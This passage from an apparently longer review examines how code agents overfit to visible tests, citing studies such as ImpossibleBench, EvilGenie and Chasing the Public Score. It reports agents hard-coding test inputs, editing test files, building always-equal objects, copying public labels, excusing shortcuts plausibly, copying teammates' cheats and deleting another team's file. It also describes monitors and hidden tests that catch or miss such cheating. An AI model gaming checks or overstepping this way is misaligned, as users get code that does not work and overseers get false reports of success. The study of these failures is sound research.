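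The shortest-tour problem gave a more mixed result. Lv and colleagues also ran the original program with one setting changed, which reduced its figure to 0.022% on the visible problems and 0.014% on the hidden ones. All four agents' programs beat this version on the visible problems, but none did on the hidden ones, though Kimi K3's came very close. GPT-6 Astra's program was the best of the four on the visible problems and the worst on the hidden ones, mainly because it did badly on the two largest maps. The agents had found real improvements over the original program, but their extra advantage over the changed setting didn't carry over to the hidden problems.

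### What separates the cases

The number of testing rounds doesn't distinguish the cases where feedback improved code from those where it caused overfitting. In Gallego's study, models wrote fingerprints within 15 rounds, while the agents that improved the glass-cutting and truck-loading programs could run up to 50 full evaluations. Task length may matter mostly because a fixed number of tests covers less of a larger program.

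Which conditions the visible tests vary seems to matter more. In the scheduling task, each full evaluation ran the program ten times on each of 60 problems and measured schedule length, the quantity the user wanted to reduce. A program could score well only by finding good schedules for many different inputs. Gallego's kernels failed when something the visible tests had kept constant changed, such as the value of d, and many SpecBench programs failed on combinations that no visible test contained.

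The way researchers measure overfitting also affects how much of it they find. Gallego and Lv and colleagues ran the original program on the hidden cases, so they could tell whether a change had made it better or worse. SpecBench compares scores on an easier suite and a harder one, so part of the gap between them would probably remain even if the agents had never seen a test.

Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. This should have closed the gap if agents had failed on combinations only because no visible test required them. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together once tests required it. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the combinations in those other tasks were hard to build. This means that much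 of what SpecBench calls reward hacking may be a limit of ability, which better tests can reveal but not remove.

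## When do agents knowingly write code for the visible tests?

Limited ability can explain many failures on hidden tests, but it can't explain the SpecBench compiler that looked up stored outputs or the AgentSWE builder that hard-coded its two examples.

### Telling special-casing from a mistake

The agent's first edit to `highest`, which started `best` at 0, is a general rule with a fault in it. Suppose the agent had written this instead:

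```python
def highest(scores):
    if scores == [3, 9, 4]:
        return 9
    return None
```

The function passes both visible tests but only one of the four hidden tests, the one for an empty tuple. The agent's first edit also passed just one of the four, so a hidden score can't show which program was an honest mistake.

Reading the code can show whether an agent knowingly wrote it for the visible tests. If a function meant to find the largest number has a branch for a test's exact input, that branch is hard to mistake for an attempt at the task. Subtler code is harder to judge, such as the kernel in Gallego's study that was fast only at the benchmark's setting. The reasons an agent states in its comments, reasoning or final message may settle such a case, but an agent can also give a respectable reason for a shortcut, or none.

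A test that contradicts the task gives stronger evidence. An agent that follows the task must fail this test, so an agent that passes it has followed the test instead of the task.

### Tests that correct code must fail

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built contradictory tests for 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They had a model alter the existing tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces the expected value in a single test, so `highest([3, 9, 4])` might have to return 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so the same call must return both 9 and 4.

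The agent can read both the task and the tests. Its instructions are to put the task first and, if a test is wrong, to stop and explain the problem rather than write code to pass it. It can submit code up to ten times and sees which tests failed. A correct program returns 9 and fails, and an accidental error is unlikely to produce exactly the altered value, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, which makes 0% the ideal score.

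For the SWE-bench issues, an altered test was kept only if both the developers' fix and the unrepaired code failed it. Passing a conflicting test is therefore very strong evidence that an agent knowingly wrote code for the test. The evidence is a little weaker for one-off changes, because code based on another reasonable reading of a vague issue could pass honestly. The LiveCodeBench problems had no standard solutions, so their altered tests could not be checked this way.

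GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%, and the average across all models tested was 38%. The agents cheated much less on short programs, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

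Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a difficult task even if it is only looking for a shortcut.

The rates include agents that edited the test file, which is tampering rather than fitting code to a test. Editing the test file was the main method of the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing.

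Some agents wrote elaborate code to pass the tests. One conflicting test for Django required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 put the error code in a new class that counts as equal to any string, and explained in a comment that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". For another Django test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised the exact database options in the test, counted the calls and returned a different name on the second call. It named the test in a comment. In both cases the comment matches what the code does, and it is difficult to see either as a misunderstanding.

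In other cases, the agent's intent is unclear. One issue asked for Django to replace the outdated setting `db` with `database`, but the altered test required `db` to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 gave `db` precedence and justified this as backward compatibility. A second model, monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or had misread the task.

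### What happens when agents can't see or edit the tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. With full access, agents could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, agents could read the tests, but the grader undid any edits before scoring. In the third setting, agents could not see the tests.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks, whose tests were correct. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance. It reduced cheating most among models that usually cheated by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still special-case inputs or write objects that compare as equal to anything.

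Agents can't write code for an altered value they can't see, so the near-zero rate doesn't show that they became more honest. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs that the agents had made general enough to handle unexpected tests.

The loss of honest performance probably has the same cause, because correct tests can supply details that a task description leaves out, as in BOBA. An agent can use an expected value either to fake a result or to learn what the user wants, and read-only access allows both. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where feasible. If special-casing is the main worry, hiding them is the better choice, because agents can still special-case tests they can read.

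### Instructions, retries and permission to stop

Prompt wording can change the cheating rate as much as test access does. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to follow the specification and pass all the tests on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. "Cheated" is a harsh word when the user has asked for passing tests, but the rate also stayed above 85% when the prompt mentioned only the specification and a ban on editing tests. It fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 when the prompt told the models to stop at a flawed test, explain the flaw and not tailor the code to it. The choice of prompt didn't significantly change performance on the original problems.

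Prompt wording mattered less on repository tasks. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Averaged over the models, letting an agent see its failures and resubmit raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, perhaps because an agent has more reason to cheat after several honest attempts have failed.

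Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. Much of these two models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on having no accepted way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

### Special-casing when the problem can be solved

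Most visible tests are correct, so the rates on impossible tasks don't show how often agents special-case in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all with correct tests. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, the visible test cases and a script to run them. After a failure, the script showed the input, expected output and actual output. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

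Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table separates these from the other 145. Codex ran GPT-5, Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Submission | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
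| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hard-coded, ambiguous problems only | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A heuristic program follows some method but doesn't solve the general problem. It might search properly on small inputs and always return 0 on large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call such programs misaligned but not reward hacking, since they could be the agent's best effort. Claude Code's high rate shows how much a measured cheating rate can depend on whether researchers count heuristic programs as cheating.

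Plain hard-coding was rare when the tests were right, with 4 cases in 435 submissions. On the ambiguous problems it occurred in 9 of 27. Some of these problems had several valid answers, and the tests accepted only an arbitrary one, so no legitimate program could reliably pass. Gabor and colleagues contrast GPT-5's 4 out of 9 on the ambiguous problems with its rate of around 0% on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, where it also had tools. They suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench may also have contributed to the difference.

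### Do hidden tests help if a model can judge the code?

Gabor and colleagues tried three ways to detect reward hacking. They ran the held-out cases, checked for changes to the test files, and asked a language model to judge the final code against the problem statement. A person then reviewed the flagged submissions.

The held-out tests added little to the verdicts of the judge, GPT-5. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known case. Using the held-out tests to identify cheating produced more errors. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test. Some hard-coded programs failed even the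 visible tests, so a search for programs that pass only the visible tests would have missed them.

Hidden tests are still worth keeping despite this evidence. The judges had only 12 examples of reward hacking to find, and people mostly reviewed submissions that one of the three methods had flagged, so a shortcut that all three missed would probably not have been counted. Contest programs are also short. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where changes can span several files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so it doesn't rely on judges or human inspection.

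The held-out cases were also a weak hidden test, because they were a random sample from the same suite as the visible cases and shared its gaps. Even so, no program that hard-coded answers to an unambiguous problem passed all the held-out cases. Gabor and colleagues therefore see held-out tests as an easy way to reduce the number of programs a judge has to read.

The judge estimates whether the agent made a genuine attempt at the problem, while the hidden test checks whether the code works. More than a third of Claude Code's submissions were genuine attempts but wrong, so they are of little use to someone who needs working code.

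### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

An agent may start honestly and turn to the visible answers only when a user keeps asking for better results. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chasing the Public Score*, using machine learning tasks in which an agent writes code to train a model and the user watches the model's score on a public set of examples. The agent's workspace contained the correct labels for that set, so the set worked like visible tests whose expected outputs the agent could read. A private set served as the hidden test.

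In a small trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of a task that required predicting a category from census data. After each round, the user reported the public score and asked for an improvement. All ten runs reached 100% on the public set by exploiting its labels, while average accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first did this in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

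In the main experiment, 13 agents attempted each of 34 tasks with tables, text or images three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. A model judged the code from each round, and Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if at least one round used the public labels as a shortcut. They counted 403 exploitative runs (30%), with at least one on every task. The rate was 61.0% for the GPT models and 27.3% for the Claude models. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did.

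The two families also exploited the public labels differently. In 94.1% of the GPT models' exploitative rounds, the code copied the labels into its answers, which is pure special-casing. The Claude models more often trained on the labels (70.8% of their exploitative rounds). This makes the public score meaningless, but it is a less clear case of working only for the visible score, because the extra training data could improve the trained model's real predictions.

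Agents that did better on the private set tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Under stronger pressure from the user, the first exploit came at round 4.08 on average, instead of round 19.67. As in ImpossibleBench, explicitly forbidding exploits made a large difference. In one comparison, it cut the share of runs that exploited the labels from 100% to 8.3%.

### Rates in late 2026

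Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

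These rates cover more than special-casing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker also counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. A low score suggests that an agent behaves well in general, but it doesn't show how often the agent would fit code to a visible test.

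*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. It reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents running six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Agents rarely cheated when working alone.

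An AI reviewer's rejection of a teammate's cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty submission record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A team of agents that shares its submissions may therefore need to remove special-cased code from the record, because agents can still copy code that is marked as rejected.

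## What does each level of failure detail add to a repair attempt?

How much a failure message helps an honest agent depends on whether the agent doesn't know which line is wrong or has misunderstood what the user wants.

### From verdict to trace

Adnan and Kuhn's inequality ranks a verdict, a returned value and an execution trace by how much each can reveal about the location of a fault. They measure this with mutual information,

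I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o).

H(L) is the uncertainty about the faulty line L before any feedback, and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty left after feedback o. If n lines are equally likely to be faulty, H(L) is log₂ n bits, so 5 bits are enough to identify one faulty line among 32.

Suppose a function has four lines, one of which is faulty, and each line is equally likely to be the faulty one. On one test, the function should return 9. It returns 0 if the fault is in line 1 or line 2, returns 7 if the fault is in line 3, and still returns 9 if the fault is in line 4.

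| Feedback | What it distinguishes | Information about the faulty line |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Line 4 from the rest | 0.81 bits |
| Returned value | Line 3, line 4, and lines 1 and 2 as a pair | 1.5 bits |
| Trace | All four lines, if each fault leaves different values | 2 bits |

The last value in the trace is the returned value, so anyone with the trace also has the value. Anyone with the value can compare it with 9 and work out the verdict. Going from trace to value to verdict can merge cases, as when lines 1 and 2 both lead to 0, but it can never separate cases that have already merged. Hence the inequality, with b for the verdict, y for the value and τ for the trace:

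I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a message can add information about the message's cause.

A verdict often carries far less than its maximum of one bit. Adnan and Kuhn imagine 1,000 possible edits, of which exactly one is right and all are equally likely. Finding the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the agent tries one edit, the verdict carries on average

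(1/1,000) · log₂ 1,000 + (999/1,000) · log₂(1,000/999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

A pass would end the search, but a failure is far more likely, and it rules out one edit and reduces the uncertainty by only 0.0014 bits. An agent that sees only verdicts must therefore rely mostly on its own judgment about which edits are plausible.

### Why more information may not help

An agent that has its own code and the failing input could, in principle, work out the whole trace without running anything, so a recorded trace mainly saves it that work. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of a model that simulates each step of a program correctly 98% of the time. It gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With a recorded trace, the model only has to judge whether each value makes sense.

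A longer message can also hurt a repair attempt by making the important part harder to find. The extra text removes no information, but a particular model may extract less from the message.

### Traces against fresh programs

To test whether traces help in practice, Adnan and Kuhn used four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first ran an ordinary repair loop, in which the model wrote one program and revised it up to five times. When an assertion failed on a test with visible details, the loop showed the model the input and the expected and actual outputs. They kept the unsolved tasks that ended in a failed assertion.

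They then retried each of these tasks both with a new loop of up to six programs, which added a trace to the feedback on failed assertions, and with six new independent programs. The table shows how many tasks each method solved in total across the four models.

| Benchmark | Tasks left unsolved | Fresh programs | Loop with one trace | Loop with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
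| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, one trace beat fresh sampling for every model. It solved 29.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the trace, which doesn't match the count of 299.)

Some of this advantage may not come from the trace. The loop also showed the model the failing input and expected output, which it didn't see when writing the fresh programs. The same tests then graded the code, so a program fitted to them would count as a success. A second run of the ordinary loop, without traces, would separate the effect of the trace from that of the other details, but Adnan and Kuhn didn't report one. The ordinary loop had already failed on these tasks once, but a second run would probably solve some of them by luck. The first program in the new loop solved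 about 96 of the 299 tasks before the model had seen any trace.

On LiveCodeBench, the difference between 22 and 29 could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Some of its tests returned only a verdict, with no trace, but traces didn't help much even on the tests whose details the model could see. The share of tasks that passed those tests was 27.8% after the ordinary loop and 28.5% after the loop with one trace. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models fail competition problems mainly because they choose the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint. The trace would then accurately record the run of a program built on the wrong idea. This is plausible, but they didn't classify the failures to check it.

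On BigCodeBench, traces cut the share of revisions identical to the previous program from 28% to 8%, a large reduction in the anchoring that Verma found. Larger models also seemed to benefit more from traces. Fresh sampling solved 26.2% of the leftover tasks for the 7B model but only 15.9% for the 72B model, while the loop with one trace stayed between about 27% and 33%. A strong model that starts again without feedback may write the same wrong program. It is unknown whether this holds for current models, since Adnan and Kuhn tested one older family and ran each set-up once.

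On every benchmark, repair attempts given one trace solved more tasks in total than those given all the traces, though this didn't hold for every model. On BigCodeBench, adding one trace made each call about 15% longer, but the loop needed fewer calls and used 3.9% fewer total tokens than the original loop. Adding all the traces raised the total by 28.2%.

### Small repairs and new ideas

Detailed feedback can also keep a model too close to its failed program. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 models four kinds of feedback on 165 CodeContests problems. The simplest was a verdict, the second gave the expected and actual values for failed tests, and the third added the tests that had passed. For the most detailed, a debugger split the program into blocks and listed intermediate values, and the model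 had to find the faulty block.

Each conversation allowed up to three programs. In the table, a budget of three means one conversation and one submission. A budget of 300 means many conversations, from which the researchers submitted up to 100 programs, chosen by their results on the public tests. The first row shows results for the same number of programs generated independently, without feedback.

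| Feedback | 8B, budget of 3 | 8B, budget of 300 | 70B, budget of 3 | 70B, budget of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, independent programs | 11.9% | 28.0% | 27.3% | 53.5% |
| Verdict | 10.9% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 55.9% |
| Failed tests | 10.9% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 56.2% |
| Failed and passed tests | 10.7% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Debugger | 9.9% | 29.1% | 26.5% | 54.8% |

Showing the values from failed tests helped almost no more than reporting only whether the tests passed. One reason may be that the problem descriptions already included the public tests as examples, as in RLEF, so the failure messages revealed no new requirements. The debugger provided the most information of the four types of feedback but led to the worst results, though by small margins.

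Zheng and colleagues then measured how similar each program was to the one before it, ignoring variable names and formatting. More detailed feedback made successive programs more alike. They call this exploitative, because the model patches its existing program. A model that tries a different approach is exploratory. Patching works well for a simple bug, but a program with the wrong algorithm usually needs a new approach.

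The number of attempts matters too. When the prompt told the 70B model to fix the failing test, instead of "Give it another try", its score rose from 24.1% to 25.2% with three attempts and fell from 56.2% to 55.7% with 300. These differences are tiny, but they fit the idea that patching is more useful when attempts are few and that varied solutions are more useful when there are many.

Adnan and Kuhn found the opposite effect on similarity, with traces leading to larger edits. The two studies may not conflict. Adnan and Kuhn used tasks on which the models were already stuck and often repeating themselves, so almost any new information could have broken the pattern. The debugger prompt also asked the model to pick out one block, which encourages a local patch.

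Prompting the models to reason after a failure helped more than adding detail. With a budget of three, it raised GPT-4o's score from 23.1% to 31.5% and that of the largest Llama 3.1 model from 35.4% to 40.1%. Newer models often reason at length without such a prompt, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

### More tests or a better explanation

Detail had a much larger effect in *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which varied how many tests a model saw and who explained the failure. The benchmark uses 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, which average 5.6 tests each. A model could revise its program for up to ten turns and saw results from the first three tests, all the tests, or none.

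GPT-4o wrote the explanations. As a "novice", it mostly put the test results into words. As an "expert", it compared the program with a correct solution and described what to change. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models solved within ten turns.

| Model | No tests | First three tests | All tests | All tests, novice | Expert, no tests | All tests, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
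| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 60.3% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 37.7% | 37.5% | 48.2% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 54.3% | 75.9% | 57.1% |

Results from three tests raised GPT-4's score by 14.3 points, and results from the remaining tests added another 10.2. The first gain is better evidence of correct code, because many tasks had other tests that the model couldn't see. Neither gain shows that feedback beats resampling, because the experiment had no condition that sampled ten new programs.

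DeepSeek-Coder gained only about two points from raw test results, and another 10.7 points when GPT-4o explained them. Olausson and colleagues found a similar effect when a stronger model diagnosed a weaker one's failures. The weaker model may have been able to repair the code but not to interpret the failure.

Expert feedback helped most, but producing it required a correct solution. The feedback doesn't seem to have simply revealed the code, because GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the tasks after one round of it, compared with 97.9% when Han and colleagues showed the model the correct solution itself.

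Extra information can make repair worse. Qwen1.5 32B's score with expert feedback fell from 75.9% to 57.1% when the prompt also included all the test results. The researchers suspect that weaker models struggle to combine several kinds of feedback.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared messages more fairly by giving the model one repair attempt with each. It used 572 faulty programs, including 178 from SWE-bench Verified, and averaged the results over five models.

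| Message | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Warnings from a code checker | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model without the solution | 48.8% |
| Advice from a model with the solution | 62.9% |

Giving the model test results added 4.8 points over telling it only that the code was wrong. The code checker's warnings and the advice from a model that didn't have the solution both did worse than that simple statement, even though they contained more text. Evidently, feedback has to be relevant and correct to help, and a detailed message can make the model look for the bug in the wrong place.

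### Pointing to a suspicious line

A message can also name the line that is probably at fault without giving a full trace. *FLARE* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find this line, using 10,504 faulty programs with the first wrong token marked. Models tend to be less confident when they write a bug, so the small model bases its hint on the code and the probability the code-writing model gave each token, without using the failed test.

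The researchers tested the prompt with and without the hint. GPT-4o-mini had up to five rounds of repair, with one revision per round.

| What the model saw | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first program only) | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Execution feedback | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Verdict and suspicious line | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Execution feedback and suspicious line | 54.9% | 58.5% |

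Adding a small model's guess at the faulty line to ordinary execution feedback raised the number of solved tasks by about 8 out of 175 on LiveCodeBench and 54 out of 1,140 on BigCodeBench. This is cleaner evidence than the trace experiment because the rest of the message stayed the same. The hint helped even though the small model ranked the faulty line first in only 67 of 100 failed LiveCodeBench programs.

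One LiveCodeBench task was to choose foods within a calorie limit so that the lowest of three vitamin totals was as high as possible. The first program calculated the best total for each vitamin in a separate table, so it could spend the whole calorie limit three times. The failed test showed that the answer was wrong but not why. The hint pointed only to the line that set up the tables, but it led the model to a new approach in which all three vitamins shared one limit.

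A single chain of repairs with these hints still solved fewer tasks than choosing the best of ten fresh GPT-4o-mini programs, which scored 63.4% on LiveCodeBench and 62.0% on BigCodeBench. But on LiveCodeBench the repairs used about a fifth as many tokens.

Yao and colleagues also tried ten revisions per round, each with a different suspicious line. GPT-4o-mini then reached 65.1% and 69.7%, using about 12% more tokens on LiveCodeBench than the ten fresh programs did. Two newer models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also did better on both benchmarks with this search than with ten fresh programs. But the researchers removed the hint only for GPT-4o-mini, so it's unclear how much the hint contributed to the newer models' gains.

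### Crashes, wrong values and misread tasks

For a crash, a traceback is usually enough. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a program called a function with too many arguments. The traceback showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. When told only that the code was wrong, the model made a superficial change and left the error in place. The code checker's warnings about unused arguments didn't lead to a working fix either. Crashes were also a small share of the failures left after Adnan and Kuhn's ordinary repair loop. Failed assertions accounted for 79% of the unsolved tasks on BigCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval. Adnan and Kuhn recommend reserving traces for failed assertions, although they didn't test traces on crashes.

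When a program returns a wrong value, the most useful basic message gives the input, the expected output and the actual output. If the model has interpreted the task correctly but made a coding mistake, pointing out a suspicious line or showing one execution trace can help it find the mistake. More traces are less likely to help. If the program uses the wrong algorithm, the evidence suggests that writing a new program works better than examining the old one more closely.

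A model that has misread the task needs a different kind of help, because its code may correctly implement the wrong behavior. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) notes that a failed test can reflect a poor specification as well as faulty code. A trace of `highest([])` shows where the 0 came from, but the agent needs the expected value `None` or a clearer description to learn that 0 is wrong. Revealing the expected value also gives the agent an answer to copy, though hiding the test didn't prevent overfitting in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

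An explanation can supply the missing requirement without revealing the answer. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of hint. The lowest describes only the symptom, such as an output that is too large. The next four describe the kind of input that fails, the information the program fails to track, the suspicious region and the missing rule. The highest suggests how to write the fix. The model repairing the code never sees the hidden inputs or expected outputs. If the model has misread the task, the missing rule is probably the most useful level, while a pointer to the suspicious region may add little. A model with access to the correct program writes the hints, so this method works only where a correct solution already exists.

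Better hints can't overcome every limit on a model's ability. Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that were still wrong after repair with FLARE. In 253 cases, the model couldn't find the right algorithm or carry out the necessary reasoning, and in 88 it had misinterpreted the task. In the other 77, the program failed to track something correctly over a long series of steps. The researchers suggest that feedback on intermediate values might help with these.

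## What do current training environments show the model when a test fails?

Published training environments differ widely in what they show the model when a test fails, and their descriptions often omit some of these details. Builders have to choose the failure message in advance, for thousands of tasks, without knowing whether the model's code will crash or return a wrong value, or whether the model will misread the request.

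### Four choices in every environment

The environment's builder decides which tests the model may run. In a repository, these could be the project's old tests, a few examples of the new behaviour, or only tests the model writes itself. Leaving a test out of the prompt doesn't hide it, because a model with a copy of the repository can find the file.

The builder also decides what a test run returns. If the policy works at a command line, it receives whatever the test runner prints, minus anything the scaffold cuts. If a harness runs the tests, the builder writes the message and can include anything from a pass/fail verdict to a trace.

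An environment can run the grading tests after the episode ends, without showing the model the result. It can also return a score and let the model submit again, in which case the grading tests become visible tests.

The tests that determine the reward may be the same ones that produced the feedback, a separate set, or a mixture. RLEF, for instance, gives feedback from public tests but bases the reward on both public and private tests. The repair agent in *ExecCritic* trains on feedback from a test whose source code it can't read.

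### How documented environments choose

Five recent papers describe these choices in some detail. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* has a model make repeated attempts at short problems. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes working functions from open-source projects and has the model write them again. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses 1,700 expert-written tasks in repositories and at the command line. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to design web pages. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs together with machine-checked proofs.

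| Environment | What the policy can check | What it sees after a failure | Do the grading checks report during the episode? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, exploration | Public tests | On competition problems, one error or up to two wrong answers | Public tests do, private ones don't | Public tests |
| The same paper, training problems | All tests | On competition problems, the first failure | Yes | All tests |
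| Ye and colleagues | Its own tests and any left in the project | Output of its own commands | No | Hidden tests, pass or fail |
| Mehta and colleagues | Its own tests and any in the repository | Output of its own commands | Tests of the requested behaviour don't | Share of requested checks passed, or zero after a regression |
| Choubey and colleagues | Public functional tests and some design checks | Test results, design warnings and a description of the page | Some design measures do, at looser thresholds | Functional tests, design measures and model judges |
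| Ma and colleagues | The program verifier | Which parts of the proof failed, and where | Yes, except for some hidden checks | Best submission's score |

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* describes its test failure messages in unusual detail. On competition problems, if any test crashes, the harness shows the model only the first crash. Otherwise it shows the first timeout or, if there are no timeouts, the first output in the wrong format. If every failure is a plain wrong answer, it shows at most two, choosing those with the shortest text, and includes the input, expected output and actual output for each. The whole message is limited to 2,000 characters.

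For MBPP+, the same paper uses a different message, which gives the number of public assertions passed and lists each failed one with its exception. After the first edit to `highest`, the model would see `assert highest([]) is None` and an assertion error. A plain Python assertion error doesn't include the returned value, so the model would have to work out that the function returned 0.

The split between public and private tests applies only while the model searches for solutions with its weights fixed. To collect attempts for training, the researchers use a separate set of problems and draw on all the tests for both feedback and reward. Training therefore lacks the protection against copied answers that RLEF's split provides, although the final evaluation uses other problems.

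Ye and colleagues hide all tests of the missing function from the policy. They delete the project's old ones and keep the new ones outside the policy's container until grading. The reward is only pass or fail. Since the policy can't learn requirements from these tests, the task description has to state everything they check. An agent therefore reviews every assertion and replaces those the description doesn't support, such as a check on the exact wording of an error message.

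### Detailed rewards, silent graders

An environment can hide its grading tests and still give a detailed reward. Mehta and colleagues run their checks when the episode ends and compute

R = G × (F₁ + … + F_n) / n.

Each F is the result, from 0 to 1, of one check of the requested behaviour. G is 1 if all the pass-to-pass tests pass and 0 if any fails. A policy that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one old behaviour scores 0.

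The version of `highest` that handles every empty input but still starts `best` at 0 passes the empty-tuple test, the only fail-to-pass test among the four hidden tests. Its reward is 0 because it fails the pass-to-pass tests on negative numbers. If the reward were the share of hidden tests passed, it would earn 0.5.

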